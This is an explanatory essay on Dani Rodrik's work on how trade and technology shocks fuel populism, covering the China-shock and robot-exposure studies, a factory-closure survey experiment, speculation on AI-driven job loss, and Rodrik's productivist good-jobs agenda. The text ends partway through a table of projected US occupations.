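# Dani Rodrik on economic disruption, populism and the politics of technological change

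## How Rodrik explains the populist backlash against globalization

Dani Rodrik, an economist and professor of international political economy at Harvard Kennedy School, has studied for about three decades what happens inside countries when they open their markets. His 1997 book, *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?*, warned that international economic integration could contribute to social disintegration within countries, and that if governments handled the strain badly, support for open markets might erode until protectionism returned. *The Globalization Paradox* (2011) turned this warning into a general claim about democracy and world markets. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, Rodrik wrote two long papers on the causes of the backlash: *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (2017), published in a journal in 2018, and *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (2020),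 published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2021. His latest book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), looks for policies that would strengthen the middle class, reduce global poverty and slow climate change without sacrificing one of these aims for another.

Rodrik calls the economic integration since the 1990s hyper-globalization. The trade system set up after the Second World War dealt mainly with tariffs and other barriers at the border. It left each country free to write its own regulations, control flows of capital and protect sensitive sectors such as farming or garments. From the late 1980s, trade agreements began to cover domestic rules as well, and free movement of capital became the norm.

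Rodrik uses "populism" as a loose label for movements that oppose the establishment and claim to speak for the people against elites. Left-wing populists direct their supporters' anger at the wealthy and large corporations, while right-wing populists direct it at foreigners and minorities. Populists are often hostile to trade, but not always. American Populists of the 1890s wanted lower tariffs because they thought tariffs enriched Northeastern industrialists at the expense of ordinary people. Many Brexit campaigners also promised freer trade.

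In the 2011 book Rodrik described a political trilemma in which a country cannot fully have democracy, national sovereignty and deep economic integration at the same time. *Taming globalization*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a sovereign state that integrates deeply has to restrain its domestic politics, while countries that want both deep integration and democracy have to hand some sovereignty to supranational authorities. Rodrik would rather give up some of the integration. It is uncertain how strictly the three goals conflict. *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, a statistical test on 139 countries from 1975 to 2016, found the three-way trade-off among developing countries, but only a trade-off between globalization and sovereignty in industrialized countries. The result for industrialized countries is a slight problem for Rodrik, because his account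 of the backlash is mostly about rich democracies.

Rodrik partly attributes the backlash to political leaders' tendency to deny that there was any choice about globalization. His December 2025 slide lecture, *Globalization* (Rodrik 2025), quotes Bill Clinton, who in 2001 called globalization "the economic equivalent of a force of nature, like wind or water", and Tony Blair, who said in 2005 that one "might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer". The slides place these quotations beside a popular sense of lost control. Rodrik told Harvard Kennedy School that under hyper-globalization, integration became the end of policy and domestic social arrangements became the means. He had partly shared the leaders' view himself. In 1997 he wrote that advances in transport and communication had made much of the change irreversible and that trade barriers would rarely be the best response,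 but he refused to assume that voters would go along.

### Why trade creates losers

Rodrik expected a backlash partly because open markets had provoked one in the late nineteenth century, under the gold standard. Every European country except Britain raised its agricultural tariffs, the United States barred Chinese immigrants in 1882, and American farmers who blamed the gold standard for tight credit and low grain prices built the first movement to call itself populist. Rodrik said on the podcast Capitalisn't that, given this history, it was impossible not to expect a repeat.

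His other reason was standard trade theory, which he thinks economists played down in public. The best-known result is the Stolper-Samuelson theorem of 1941. In a model with two goods and two factors of production (say, low-skilled and high-skilled labor), opening to trade makes the owners of one factor worse off in absolute terms, not just relative to the winners. The model is very simple, but Rodrik gives a short proof that a version of the conclusion holds much more widely.

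Take a good that a country both imports and makes at home. Under competition its price equals its unit cost, and the percentage change in unit cost, ĉ, is a weighted average of the percentage changes in what each factor earns:

ĉ = θ₁ŵ₁ + θ₂ŵ₂ + … + θₙŵₙ

Each ŵ is the change in one factor's earnings, and each θ is that factor's share of costs, so the θs sum to one. If all prices are measured in units of the imported good, the price of that good is always 1. As long as the country keeps making the good, its unit cost must equal 1 before and after the opening, so ĉ is zero. Since ĉ is the average of the ŵs weighted by the θs, at least one ŵ must be zero or negative. Opening to trade also raises the price of export goods relative to imports, so that factor's earnings buy less of the export good and no more of the imported one. Where industries use factors in different proportions, one factor's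 earnings can buy strictly less of both, so cheaper imports cannot make up the loss even for a worker who spends the whole wage on them.

The proof assumes competitive markets and a home industry that survives, and it doesn't show how many people lose or how much. But its basic conclusion is ordinary economics. In a survey of the economics of tariffs, Redding (2026) also treats trade as typically producing winners and losers within countries, as other technological improvements do.

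A less familiar implication matters more for the politics. The economic waste that a tariff causes grows roughly with the square of the tariff, so removing a small tariff yields a very small gain. The redistribution depends on how far prices move, and that is roughly proportional to the tariff. As governments work their way down to the last low barriers, the net gain shrinks much faster than the transfer from losers to winners. Rodrik illustrated this with a two-good model in which the industry that competes with imports relies mainly on low-skilled labor:

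| Tariff removed | Change in low-skilled real wages | Gain in national income | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −19.44% | 4.00% | 4.9 |
| 20% | −10.61% | 1.00% | 10.6 |
| 10% | −5.56% | 0.25% | 22.2 |
| 3% | −1.72% | 0.02% | 76.6 |

The figures depend on assumptions that Rodrik chose for illustration, such as imports worth a quarter of national income. The last column compares a percentage fall in one group's wages with a percentage rise in everyone's income, so it does not show dollars lost per dollar gained. The direction of the result is still robust, because the gain from removing a tariff depends on the square of the tariff. In *A Primer on Trade and Inequality*, Rodrik (2021) guessed that by the late 1990s, if not earlier, rich countries had reached the stage where trade deals mostly redistribute income.

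His real-world example is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren found that in the places most exposed to Mexican competition, the wages of high-school dropouts grew 8 percentage points less over the 1990s than those of similar workers elsewhere. In the industries that lost the most protection, wages grew 17 percentage points less than in industries that had no protection to lose. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro estimated that the United States as a whole gained 0.08 percent. In principle the winners could have compensated the losers, but in the United States they mostly did not.

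### From economic shock to populist vote

Theory gives reason to expect that people who lose from globalization will be angry, but not that they will vote for the nationalist right. Rodrik admits that the form of the backlash was harder to predict than the backlash itself. Among European countries that have had a populist party, the populist share of the vote rose from under 5 percent in the late 1980s to more than 20 percent by 2011–15, and right-wing parties account for the entire increase. In Latin America, populism has long been strong and is mostly left-wing.

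Rodrik suggests that whether populism takes a left-wing or right-wing form depends on how people experience globalization. Latin Americans experienced it as sudden trade opening, financial crises and foreign companies taking over mines and utilities, which made the rich and foreign investors natural targets. Many Europeans experienced it as immigration. Spain and Greece, the European countries with large left-wing populist movements, fit the pattern. Both had financial collapses like those in Latin America, and a third of Spain's immigrants came from Latin America, whereas France's came mainly from Muslim-majority countries. The United States had import shocks, a financial crisis and contentious immigration together, and in 2016 populist candidates emerged on both the left and the right, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a handful of cases and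 was developed after the events.

The later paper is more systematic. Rodrik separates four routes by which an economic shock can end in a populist victory.

The simplest explanation is that people who lose out want different policies and vote for whoever offers them. Many Polish households had taken out cheap mortgages in Swiss francs, and their debts jumped when Switzerland's central bank let the franc rise. John Ahlquist, Mark Copelovitch and Stefanie Walter surveyed Poles just before the 2015 election and found that borrowers hurt by the shock were more likely to want the government to make banks bear more of the cost. Among people who had earlier voted for the governing party, franc borrowers were also more likely to switch to the right-wing populist party, Law and Justice.

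Economic hardship can also affect votes through identity. Insecure people may draw a sharper line between "us" and outsiders, or grow attached to an older social order in which they felt safe. Their votes then look cultural even though the cause was economic. Andrea Cerrato, Federico Ferrara and Francesco Ruggieri found that in American districts facing more Chinese competition, people became more hostile to immigrants and minorities, while their opinion of trade hardly changed. They also became more negative about Muslims, which job competition can't explain because Muslims are too small a part of the workforce. Rodrik thinks this indirect effect may be stronger than the direct one, and his own experiment on reactions to a factory closure also suggests this.

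An economic shock can also change what parties offer, even if no voter changes their mind. Cerrato and his co-authors analyzed the speeches of Republican presidential candidates between 2008 and 2016 and found a shift from free trade to protection, along with harsher language on immigration. In Poland, Law and Justice added relief for franc borrowers to its nationalist program. Rodrik says only that the American speeches are consistent with this mechanism, and his caution seems right because candidates change their platforms for many reasons.

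The remaining route is deliberate distraction. Rodrik and Sharun Mukand built a model in which parties can appeal either to voters' economic interests or to their identity. As inequality grows, the typical voter's interests move further from those of the rich, so a party that represents the rich gains more by changing the subject to race, religion or immigration. Rodrik's example is Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's account of the Republican Party since the 1970s, in which the party used racially charged appeals to win support from white voters of modest means for tax cuts and deregulation that mainly benefited the wealthy. Rodrik found virtually no systematic empirical work on this route, so it rests on a model and some suggestive history.

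### The evidence from elections

Rodrik began his own empirical work with a national survey of 4,270 Americans taken around the 2016 election. In it, 1,245 people said they had voted for Trump, and 154 of those recalled voting for Barack Obama in 2012. These switchers come closest to showing what changed between the two elections.

Economic worry did not help explain the Trump vote as a whole, but racial attitudes explained a great deal of it. One step up a five-point scale of hostility to racial equality was associated with a probability of voting for Trump that was 28 percentage points higher. Voters who switched from Obama to Trump, however, worried more about their finances than other respondents did. They did not place themselves in the upper social classes, and they disliked trade agreements and immigration but favored bank regulation. After Rodrik controlled for the other variables,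 Obama voters' probability of switching was about 5 points higher if they opposed trade agreements and about 8 points higher if they believed that immigrants take jobs. Those differences are sizable, since only about one in eleven Obama voters switched.

Rodrik claims only a correlation, and some of the results do not favor an economic explanation. In the same comparison, one step on the racial scale was associated with a 10-point higher probability of switching, and financial worry was no longer statistically significant once views on trade and immigration were included. Voters may also adopt the opinions of a candidate they already like, so supporting Trump could have led them to dislike trade deals.

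Studies of the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that came mainly in the 2000s, provide much stronger evidence of cause. In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) measured each local labor market's exposure to the surge. For every industry, they divided the growth in imports from China between 2000 and 2014 by the size of that industry's American market in 1991. They then averaged across industries, weighting each by its share of local employment. Strong American demand raises both imports and local employment, which could distort a raw comparison, so they predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Those exports mostly reflect the growing capacity of Chinese factories, which is unrelated to conditions in a particular American town.

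With a full set of controls, each extra percentage point of Chinese import penetration raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.67 points between 2000 and 2016. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure therefore moved about 1.3 points further toward the Republicans than one at the 25th. Autor and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2016 had the shock been smaller:

| Size of the China shock | States that change hands | Electoral votes, Clinton–Trump |
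|---|---|---|
| As it was | None | 232–306 |
| 10% smaller | Michigan | 248–290 |
| 25% smaller | Michigan, Wisconsin | 258–280 |
| 50% smaller | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 278–260 |

Rodrik cites the last row as a stark illustration of trade shocks putting populists in office. But Trump won those three states by only 0.3 to 1.2 percent of the vote, margins so small that many other factors were also decisive. The researchers call the exercise extremely restrictive because it holds everything else fixed, including who the candidates were. Still, they see little reason to think it overstates the effect, since the shock had already helped polarize Congress and may have helped Trump win the nomination.

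Their fuller study, *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), describes its evidence of an ideological realignment as "strong though not definitive". Among exposed places, majority-white districts turned to conservative Republicans, while Autor and colleagues found that majority-minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. One would expect an economic shock to split voters by race in this way if the identity route matters.

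Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig applied a similar method to fifteen European countries between 1988 and 2007. Regions with a larger China shock gave more support to nationalist parties and shifted toward the radical right, and the pattern also held for individual voters. Rodrik finds this surprising, because Europe has much stronger safety nets than the United States and its politicians seldom campaign against Chinese goods. If the finding is right, generous welfare states did not prevent the effect. The effect may be specific to that period, though, since Mauro Caselli and co-authors found no significant effect of Chinese imports on the far-right vote in Italy after 2008. By then financial distress was also adding to support for the far right. In Hungary, where many households had borrowed in foreign currency before the forint collapsed, Győző Gyöngyösi and Emil Verner attribute up to a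 fifth of the far right's gains to that debt.

### Economics or culture

Many political scientists think this research is wrong to start from economics. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart trace authoritarian populism to a slow change in values between generations. Younger people, who grew up richer, more secure and better educated, care more about personal autonomy and diversity and less about religion and the traditional family. Older and more conservative people have come to feel like strangers in their own country. They vote at higher rates but are now a minority, and Norris and Inglehart argue that losing their majority set off the backlash. Yotam Margalit argues that an economic shock may change enough votes to decide a close election and still account for only a small part of a populist party's total support.

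Rodrik mainly replies that the two camps are often answering different questions. One is why the level of populist support is so high, which culture may well explain better. The other is why that support rose so much in a short time. In *What's driving populism?*, Rodrik (2019) makes this point about racism in the United States, which was there long before Trump: "A constant cannot explain a change." He adds that statistical controls for cultural attitudes can hide an economic cause if hardship shaped those attitudes. He also notes that Norris and Inglehart themselves say economic conditions helped speed up the backlash.

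The reply works well against explanations that rest on old prejudice alone. It works less well against Norris and Inglehart, who argue that values change and whose idea of a tipping point is meant to explain how a slow trend can have a sudden effect. It also does not apply to the strongest single piece of evidence for a cultural explanation, which Rodrik reports fairly. Marco Tabellini studied American cities between 1910 and 1930, predicting how many immigrants each would receive from where earlier arrivals from the same countries had settled by 1900. Cities that received more immigrants elected more conservative representatives. Yet Tabellini found no harm to workers born in the country, whose employment rose even in the occupations where immigrants competed most. The hostility fell mainly on Catholics and Jews, whose effect on the labor market should have been no different from that of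 Protestant immigrants. The makeup of the immigrant population had changed quickly, and the backlash followed without any economic loss to explain it.

Rodrik accepts that purely cultural backlashes of this kind can happen, and he does not claim to have settled the dispute. He argues that economic shocks did much to drive the recent rise of populism, often by inflaming existing divisions. In a 2019 column he draws a bolder policy conclusion. He begins by saying that much depends on whether the cause is economic or cultural, but ends by saying that the exact mix may matter less than the remedy, which is to reduce inequality and insecurity. That follows if insecurity is what turns a latent cultural divide into a political one. But in the cities Tabellini studied, employment was already rising, so a jobs program would have had little economic damage to repair.

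## Whether job losses from technology have the same political effect

Technology and shifts in domestic demand eliminate many more factory jobs than imports do. Rodrik cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors that the China shock caused about 10 percent of the job losses in American manufacturing in the 2000s, or nearly 20 percent at most if one counts indirect effects. The estimate does not attribute the other 80 to 90 percent to technology alone, since changes in what people buy also close factories. Rodrik therefore asks in the 2020 review why globalization seems to have such an outsized effect on politics compared with technological change or ordinary business cycles.

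Voters may react more strongly to job losses from trade than to those from technology because they overestimate how many jobs trade destroys, or because politicians find it easy to stir up hostility toward foreigners. Voters may also see a job lost to trade as a different kind of loss, one that gives the government more reason to step in. Rodrik and Rafael Di Tella, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran an experiment to find out.

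### The factory-closure experiment

For *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Di Tella and Rodrik recruited Americans in the summer of 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them a dollar each to take a short survey. They dropped the fastest tenth of respondents and those who admitted to not paying attention, which left 5,685 responses.

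Each participant read a short news story about a garment plant. In six versions, the plant faced closure, 900 jobs were at risk, and an employee warned that many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to take lower-paid jobs. The first five differed only in the cause a company spokesman gave, which was automation, weak demand, bad management, or competition that was moving production to France or to Cambodia. The sixth also named Cambodia but added a sentence about unsafe conditions and child labor in developing countries. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses.

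Participants then chose one of three responses for the federal government: do nothing, give financial assistance such as unemployment compensation or training to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports. In the control group about 70 percent chose assistance, 19 percent chose to do nothing and 9 percent chose import restrictions. Economists usually recommend assistance too, because tariffs tax a narrow range of goods and encourage inefficient production at home.

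The closure stories instead raised support for import restrictions by 11 points on average, to 20 percent, and barely changed support for assistance. The effect depended heavily on the cause of the closure and on the participant's politics. The table gives the change in support for import restrictions in percentage points, with † marking changes that were not statistically significant. The last two columns leave out people who only leaned toward a candidate.

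| Cause of the closure | All participants (control: 9%) | Clinton supporters (control: 7%) | Trump supporters (control: 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | +5 | 0† | +8 |
| Weak demand | +6 | +1† | +13 |
| Bad management | +1† | −2† | +5† |
| Production moves to France | +14 | +7 | +28 |
| Production moves to Cambodia | +20 | +9 | +39 |
| Cambodia, with labor abuses | +20 | +12 | +34 |

The automation story raised demand for trade protection, even though a tariff on clothes does not stop a machine from replacing a worker. But its effect was only a quarter as large as that of the Cambodia story. Di Tella and Rodrik calculated that, among people who would not otherwise have chosen import restrictions, the Cambodia story persuaded about 23 percent to choose them and the automation story about 7 percent. The trade stories also reduced support for financial assistance, so some people who would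 otherwise have wanted to compensate workers wanted to block imports instead.

In a 2019 column, *The protectionist instinct*, Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that people care about how a job is lost as well as the loss itself. Their best evidence is the bad-management story. It was the only version that significantly increased support for assistance, and it did not significantly increase support for protection. Import restrictions help the employer as well as the workers, and participants seemed unwilling to reward managers who had caused the losses.

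A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that people choose a remedy that fits the cause. A tariff makes it less profitable to move production abroad but has little to do with automation or bad management. But this can't explain why the Cambodia story provoked a stronger reaction than the France story, since the two differed by a single word and a tariff would apply equally well to both.

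It is less clear what explains that gap. Di Tella and Rodrik argue against chauvinism as the explanation, because a chauvinist should mind losing jobs to a rich rival more than to a poor country. That isn't very convincing, since people who look down on poor countries might resent losing to them even more. Participants may have thought competition from Cambodia was unfair, but the sentence about labor abuses had no effect overall. It seemed to increase support for protection among people on Clinton's side and reduce it among people on Trump's side, though the difference was only borderline significant. In the later review, Rodrik suggests that globalization may provoke an outsized reaction because of how it interacts with existing cultural divisions. On that reading, trade, unlike automation, gives people foreigners to blame. The experiment is consistent with this but does not establish it.

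The sample was also younger and better educated than the American population. Participants read one story, about an industry that many people already associate with imports, and gave their opinions minutes later. Di Tella and Rodrik leave open whether such stories have any lasting effect.

Participants could not choose restrictions on automation, which is the most important limitation for the comparison with technology. Someone who wanted to tax robots or slow their adoption had to pick something else. The 5-point effect therefore measures how much automation increases demand for tariffs, not demand for limits on machines. Demand for such limits may be large, since 85 percent of Americans in a 2017 Pew Research Center poll favored policies to restrict machines to hazardous jobs. It is easier to endorse a policy in a poll than to choose it over alternatives, but support this high strongly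 suggests that people do not simply accept automation.

### Robots and votes

People can also react to automation by changing how they vote, whatever they think about tariffs. The most detailed evidence comes from Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), who in *We Were The Robots* studied 83 elections in 14 West European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured a region's exposure to industrial robots in much the same way as other researchers had measured exposure to Chinese imports:

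Exposure of a region = Σⱼ (share of the region's workers in industry j) × (new robots in industry j per worker in that industry)

The sum covers all manufacturing industries, and the employment figures mostly date from before robots spread widely. A region that had specialized in making cars, for example, gets a high score if carmakers later installed many robots. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties, so a raw comparison could understate the political effect. To avoid this, Anelli and his co-authors predicted robot adoption in each country from adoption in the same industries elsewhere in Europe.

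A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised radical-right parties' share of the vote by 1.8 percentage points, a large effect given that these parties averaged 5.7 percent of the vote.

Regional results can't show whether the people who lost out were the ones who changed their votes. Looking at people's current jobs doesn't help much either, because an autoworker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear safe from automation. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, gender, education and region. They combined the automation risk of those jobs with the national pace of robot adoption. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points when they based the risk on workers' own perceptions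 in a 1997 survey.

Education and age also affect cultural values, so the measure could partly reflect culture. When the researchers controlled for current occupation, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, the larger estimate fell by about a quarter but remained highly significant. They point out, as Rodrik does, that such controls may remove some of the real effect.

More exposed people were less likely to support the pro-trade left and the liberal right, and more likely to support the protectionist right. The protectionist left made no significant gain. Rodrik tries to explain the same rightward tilt for globalization, and here it appears after a shock that did not come from abroad.

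Anelli and his co-authors also added the China shock to their analysis. Over the whole period, its effect was positive but small and not statistically significant, while the effect of robots hardly changed. In the years before the financial crisis alone, both effects were significant. The researchers suggest that the collapse of trade in 2008–09 made year-to-year changes in Chinese imports less important, which fits the similar result for Italy after 2008.

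The results show that automation has an effect separate from that of the China shock, but they don't establish that robots mattered more than trade. The researchers measured robot exposure person by person but Chinese imports only by region, which biases the comparison toward finding a larger effect for robots. The evidence on trade is also disputed, and Rutar (2026), in *Stop blaming globalization for right-wing populism*, calls it mixed or worse.

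Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found similar evidence for the United States in *Political machinery*. Local areas where exposure to robots had grown more before the 2016 election swung further toward Trump, relative to the Republican result in 2012. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for trade, offshoring and the share of routine jobs, and when they compared areas within the same state.

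They also estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Clinton if robot exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. She would have won the Electoral College by 278 to 260, according to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018). Autor and colleagues found that the same three states would have switched, with the same Electoral College result, if the China shock had been half as large. Both estimates can be right in such a close election, but neither can show whether imports or robots mattered more.

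### How anger over machines can turn against foreigners

The experiment and the election studies seem to disagree about how strongly people react to automation because they measure different things. Di Tella and Rodrik asked which policy people want after a factory closes, while the other researchers looked at which parties gain support where machines replace workers. A worker who loses out to a robot can vote for a nationalist party without asking for limits on robots.

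One reason this might happen is that people can't easily tell the causes of their troubles apart. A factory may automate because of competition from abroad, and a town may lose jobs to both automation and foreign competition at once. Nationalist parties promise in general terms to protect workers and restore control over impersonal forces, which can appeal to people whatever the cause of their loss. Some have also proposed taxing companies that adopt robots, so their programs are sometimes relevant to automation.

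People may also shift blame for job losses from machines to immigrants. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people in the United States and Europe who worry more about automation are also more opposed to immigration. These attitudes could coincide without one causing the other, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which participants recommended layoffs. Participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the reason was labor-saving automation than when it was a general restructuring. This is the most direct evidence that technological job loss can increase hostility toward outsiders, although choosing whom to lay off in an experiment is very different from voting. Such hostility would be an example of Rodrik's identity route, with automation as the original shock.

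The left's failure to benefit is more surprising. Workers in jobs at high risk of automation tend to say they want the government to do more about inequality, which should help parties that promise redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that these promises have lost credibility as budgets have tightened and the main parties' economic programs have converged. Automation also reduces union membership in manufacturing, and unions were once an important link between factory workers and the left. These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them.

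If this account is right, Rodrik's puzzle needs slightly different wording. Automation does seem to produce a political backlash, but much of it does not target automation.

### Whether AI has a visible culprit

Kenneth Rogoff, another Harvard economist, predicted that in the short term AI would have a bigger impact on the labor force than globalization. He made the prediction in an interview for Oliver Wyman Forum's *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally*, and then mentioned the spread of populists. In a column on AI and budget deficits, he adds that AI will probably increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

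Wages can rise even when workers receive a smaller share of output. If output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while labor's share falls from 60 to 55 percent, the average wage rises from 60 to 66. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that under competition and constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends only on capital per worker. As long as labor's share is above that level, more automation raises wages. This is a good reply to the claim that AI must make workers poorer on average. It is less reassuring about the politics, because the average wage can rise while particular workers lose a great deal, as happened with NAFTA.

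Economists also disagree about whether people need someone to blame before they react politically. In the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr 2026), greater inequality between capital and labor makes a workers' revolt more likely, whoever is responsible for the inequality. A state that represents the owners of capital can respond by regulating automation, redistributing income or repressing protest. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is weak or capital is scarce, and repression then allows more automation. The model is purely theoretical, but it illustrates that a populist vote is only one possible outcome.

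If blame does matter, AI may have a different political effect from industrial robots. Few voters could name a company that makes factory robots, but many can name OpenAI or Google. A worker whose employer replaces her with a chatbot might therefore blame a company she can name and its owners. This is an inference from Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, and they do not discuss AI in reporting it.

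The experiment gives some reason for doubt. In the automation story, the plant's own company chose to invest in the new technology, so participants had someone to blame, but their demand for protection still rose only a little. In the bad-management story, where participants clearly did blame a domestic firm, they became more willing to help the workers but not much more willing to restrict imports. By analogy, Americans who blame an American AI company might want compensation for workers, or taxes and limits on the company. Outside the United States, the same company is foreign, so job losses from AI could look much more like job losses from trade.

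People can also turn against technology directly, as English workers did when they smashed power looms during the Industrial Revolution. The gains at the time went mostly to factory owners. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46 percent but real wages by only 14 percent. Machines also replaced telephone operators and longshoremen in the twentieth century, but most American workers at the time could move into better-paid work. Frey and colleagues conclude that resistance to automation depends on how widely its benefits are shared. If so, the muted response to automation in 2018 may not be a good guide to how people will respond to AI.

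A new version of the factory-closure experiment could test this fairly easily. It would need to vary whether the story names an AI company and whether that company is foreign, and let participants choose to restrict or tax the technology.

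## Rodrik's remedy: good jobs and labor-friendly technology

### Why compensation falls short

After 2016 many business and political leaders conceded that globalization had hurt some people, and proposed to compensate them. In *Too Late to Compensate Free Trade's Losers*, Rodrik (2017) agrees that a trade deal clearly makes a country better off only if the winners compensate the losers, but he doubts that they will. The United States had a weak welfare state when it opened its markets to Mexico and China. In 1981 the Reagan administration had already cut payments under trade adjustment assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Rodrik says such programs reached "just a sliver of the affected population" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*).

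Rodrik attributes the failure to compensate people who lose from trade to what economists call time inconsistency. Before a trade deal passes, its supporters need votes, so they have a reason to promise compensation. Afterwards they have little reason to pay it, because reversing the deal would be costly for everyone and the deal may have made the winners more powerful.

Some countries do keep the promise to compensate people who lose from trade, as Rodrik points out in *Is there an Alternative to Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (2017). In *Making Globalization More Inclusive* (2018), he says compensation can work when it is part of a permanent political bargain. European welfare states support people who lose their jobs for any reason, so governments don't have to pass a new program after each trade deal. In the 2017 column, Rodrik credits these safety nets with keeping trade itself from becoming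 a major issue in European politics. They may have protected open markets but not mainstream parties, since the European regions most exposed to Chinese imports still shifted toward the radical right.

In the 2018 slides, Rodrik raises a problem with compensation that would remain even if governments kept their word. As described earlier, removing a low tariff redistributes a lot of income for a small national gain. In his illustration for a single good, removing a 40 percent tariff redistributes $5 per dollar gained, and removing a 10 percent tariff redistributes $20. Taxes and transfers also distort people's choices, which wastes some of the money. If the waste is 10 cents per dollar redistributed, full compensation for removing the 10 percent tariff costs $2 for every $1 the country gains. For the 40 percent tariff it costs only 50 cents, so the problem applies to the last stages of opening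 up, not to trade in general. Rodrik also cites Pol Antràs and co-authors, who estimate that the gains from trade would be about 15 percent larger if governments could redistribute without any waste, which means that the waste reduces the gains but leaves most of them intact.

His broadest objection applies no matter what destroys the job. In a March 2026 column, "Consumers or Workers First?", which Social Europe republished as *Beyond Affordability* (2026), Rodrik writes that losing a job reduces well-being several times as much as the lost income alone would. Work also gives people community, dignity and an identity. In his December 2025 slides, he goes further and says that money cannot make up for the loss. This may partly explain why the factory-closure stories raised support for trade protection more than for transfers.

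In the column, Rodrik criticizes progressives who judge an economy mainly by whether goods are affordable and abundant. Cafe Hayek's *Dani Rodrik, Like Many a Protectionist, Confuses Means With Ends* (2026) replies that work has value only because of what it produces. If work were valuable in itself, a person who dug holes all morning and refilled them all afternoon would serve society as well as a productive worker. This is a good argument against make-work, but Rodrik does not propose make-work. He wants workers to produce more, and he concludes that policymakers need not choose between consumers and workers. He does accept some trade-offs. Safety rules slow American home building, for example, but they have also helped reduce deaths and injuries on building sites, which he thinks can justify some loss of efficiency.

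Rodrik wants to keep the safety net and add policies that change what firms produce, how they produce it and what jobs they offer.

### The good-jobs externality and productivism

The case for these policies starts from the standard economic idea that a factory will pollute too much if it does not pay for the damage its smoke causes. Similarly, a firm that closes or automates a plant does not pay for the crime, addiction and family breakdown that may follow in the town, or for the political backlash. A firm that creates good jobs does not collect all of the benefits either. In *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs*, Rodrik (2022) calls this gap between private and social costs and benefits a good-jobs externality. Because of it, firms will create too few good jobs on their own, even if their managers make no mistakes.

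Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers estimated that when someone is out of work, it costs other people 0.21 to 0.36 times a low-income worker's wage, or $6,300 to $10,800 a year for a job that pays $30,000. The estimate includes the effects on public budgets, the family and neighbors' employment. In *Building a Good Jobs Economy*, Rodrik and Sabel (2019) think the social and political costs are much higher. Rodrik's argument also depends on how much a town gains when a bad job becomes a good one, which the estimate doesn't measure because it covers only joblessness.

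The textbook remedy is to pay firms a subsidy equal to the benefit they create for others. Rodrik thinks this would work poorly for good jobs because nobody knows how large the benefit is, what counts as a good job in a particular town, or whether a firm mainly lacks trained workers, technology or decent roads. He wants officials and firms to set provisional goals together and revise them as they learn.

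In *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem* (2021), Rodrik and his fellow Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva turn this into a four-part program. They point out that the traditional welfare state acts mostly before production, through education, and after it, through taxes and transfers. It assumes that anyone with enough schooling will find a middle-class job. If firms don't offer such jobs, retraining won't help workers get one.

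Their program would therefore tie training to particular employers, who would help design the courses. Ordinary training programs have a mixed record, but randomized trials of employer-linked ones, such as Project Quest in San Antonio, found large and lasting gains. Support for businesses would depend on good jobs rather than reward investment in general. Innovation policy would favor labor-friendly technology. Trade rules would let a country restrict imports that are cheap because workers' rights are violated, but not those that are cheap merely because wages are low. The government would first have to consult importers and exporters, who usually lose from trade protection, and find broad support among them.

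Rodrik calls the general approach productivism. *On Productivism* (Rodrik 2023) describes it as involving less trust in markets and large corporations than the free-market policies of recent decades, and less reliance on transfers and managing total demand than the postwar welfare state. It still focuses mainly on productivity, because a firm cannot keep paying good wages unless its workers produce enough to cover them. Rodrik also warns against making productivism a doctrine, since the more it succeeds, the less relevant it will be to the next set of problems.

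### From factories to services

Rodrik used to be more optimistic about manufacturing. About fifteen years ago he published a column called "The Manufacturing Imperative", and in May 2026 he explained why he had changed his mind in Social Europe's *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*. He still thinks broad industrialization is desirable, but no longer thinks it is feasible for most poor countries, because modern factories need skills and technology that those countries lack.

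In rich countries, successful factories need few workers. Rodrik shows that American manufacturing has kept a stable share of real output since the Second World War, while its share of jobs has fallen from more than a third to less than 9 percent. In South Korea, manufacturing grew from 20 to 29 percent of real output between 1990 and 2018, but its share of jobs fell from 26 to 17 percent. Korean factories stayed competitive partly by automating. Bringing factories home might therefore increase output and security without creating many jobs.

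The jobs will mostly be in services, and many of them pay badly. Rodrik uses official projections of the ten largest American occupations in 2034. Six of the ten are shown here, none of which requires a college degree:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 (millions) | Projected change by 2034 | Median annual wage in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 | +17.0% | $34,900 |
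| Stockers and order fillers | 2.8 | +8.5% | $37,090 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.8 | +6.1% | $30,480 |
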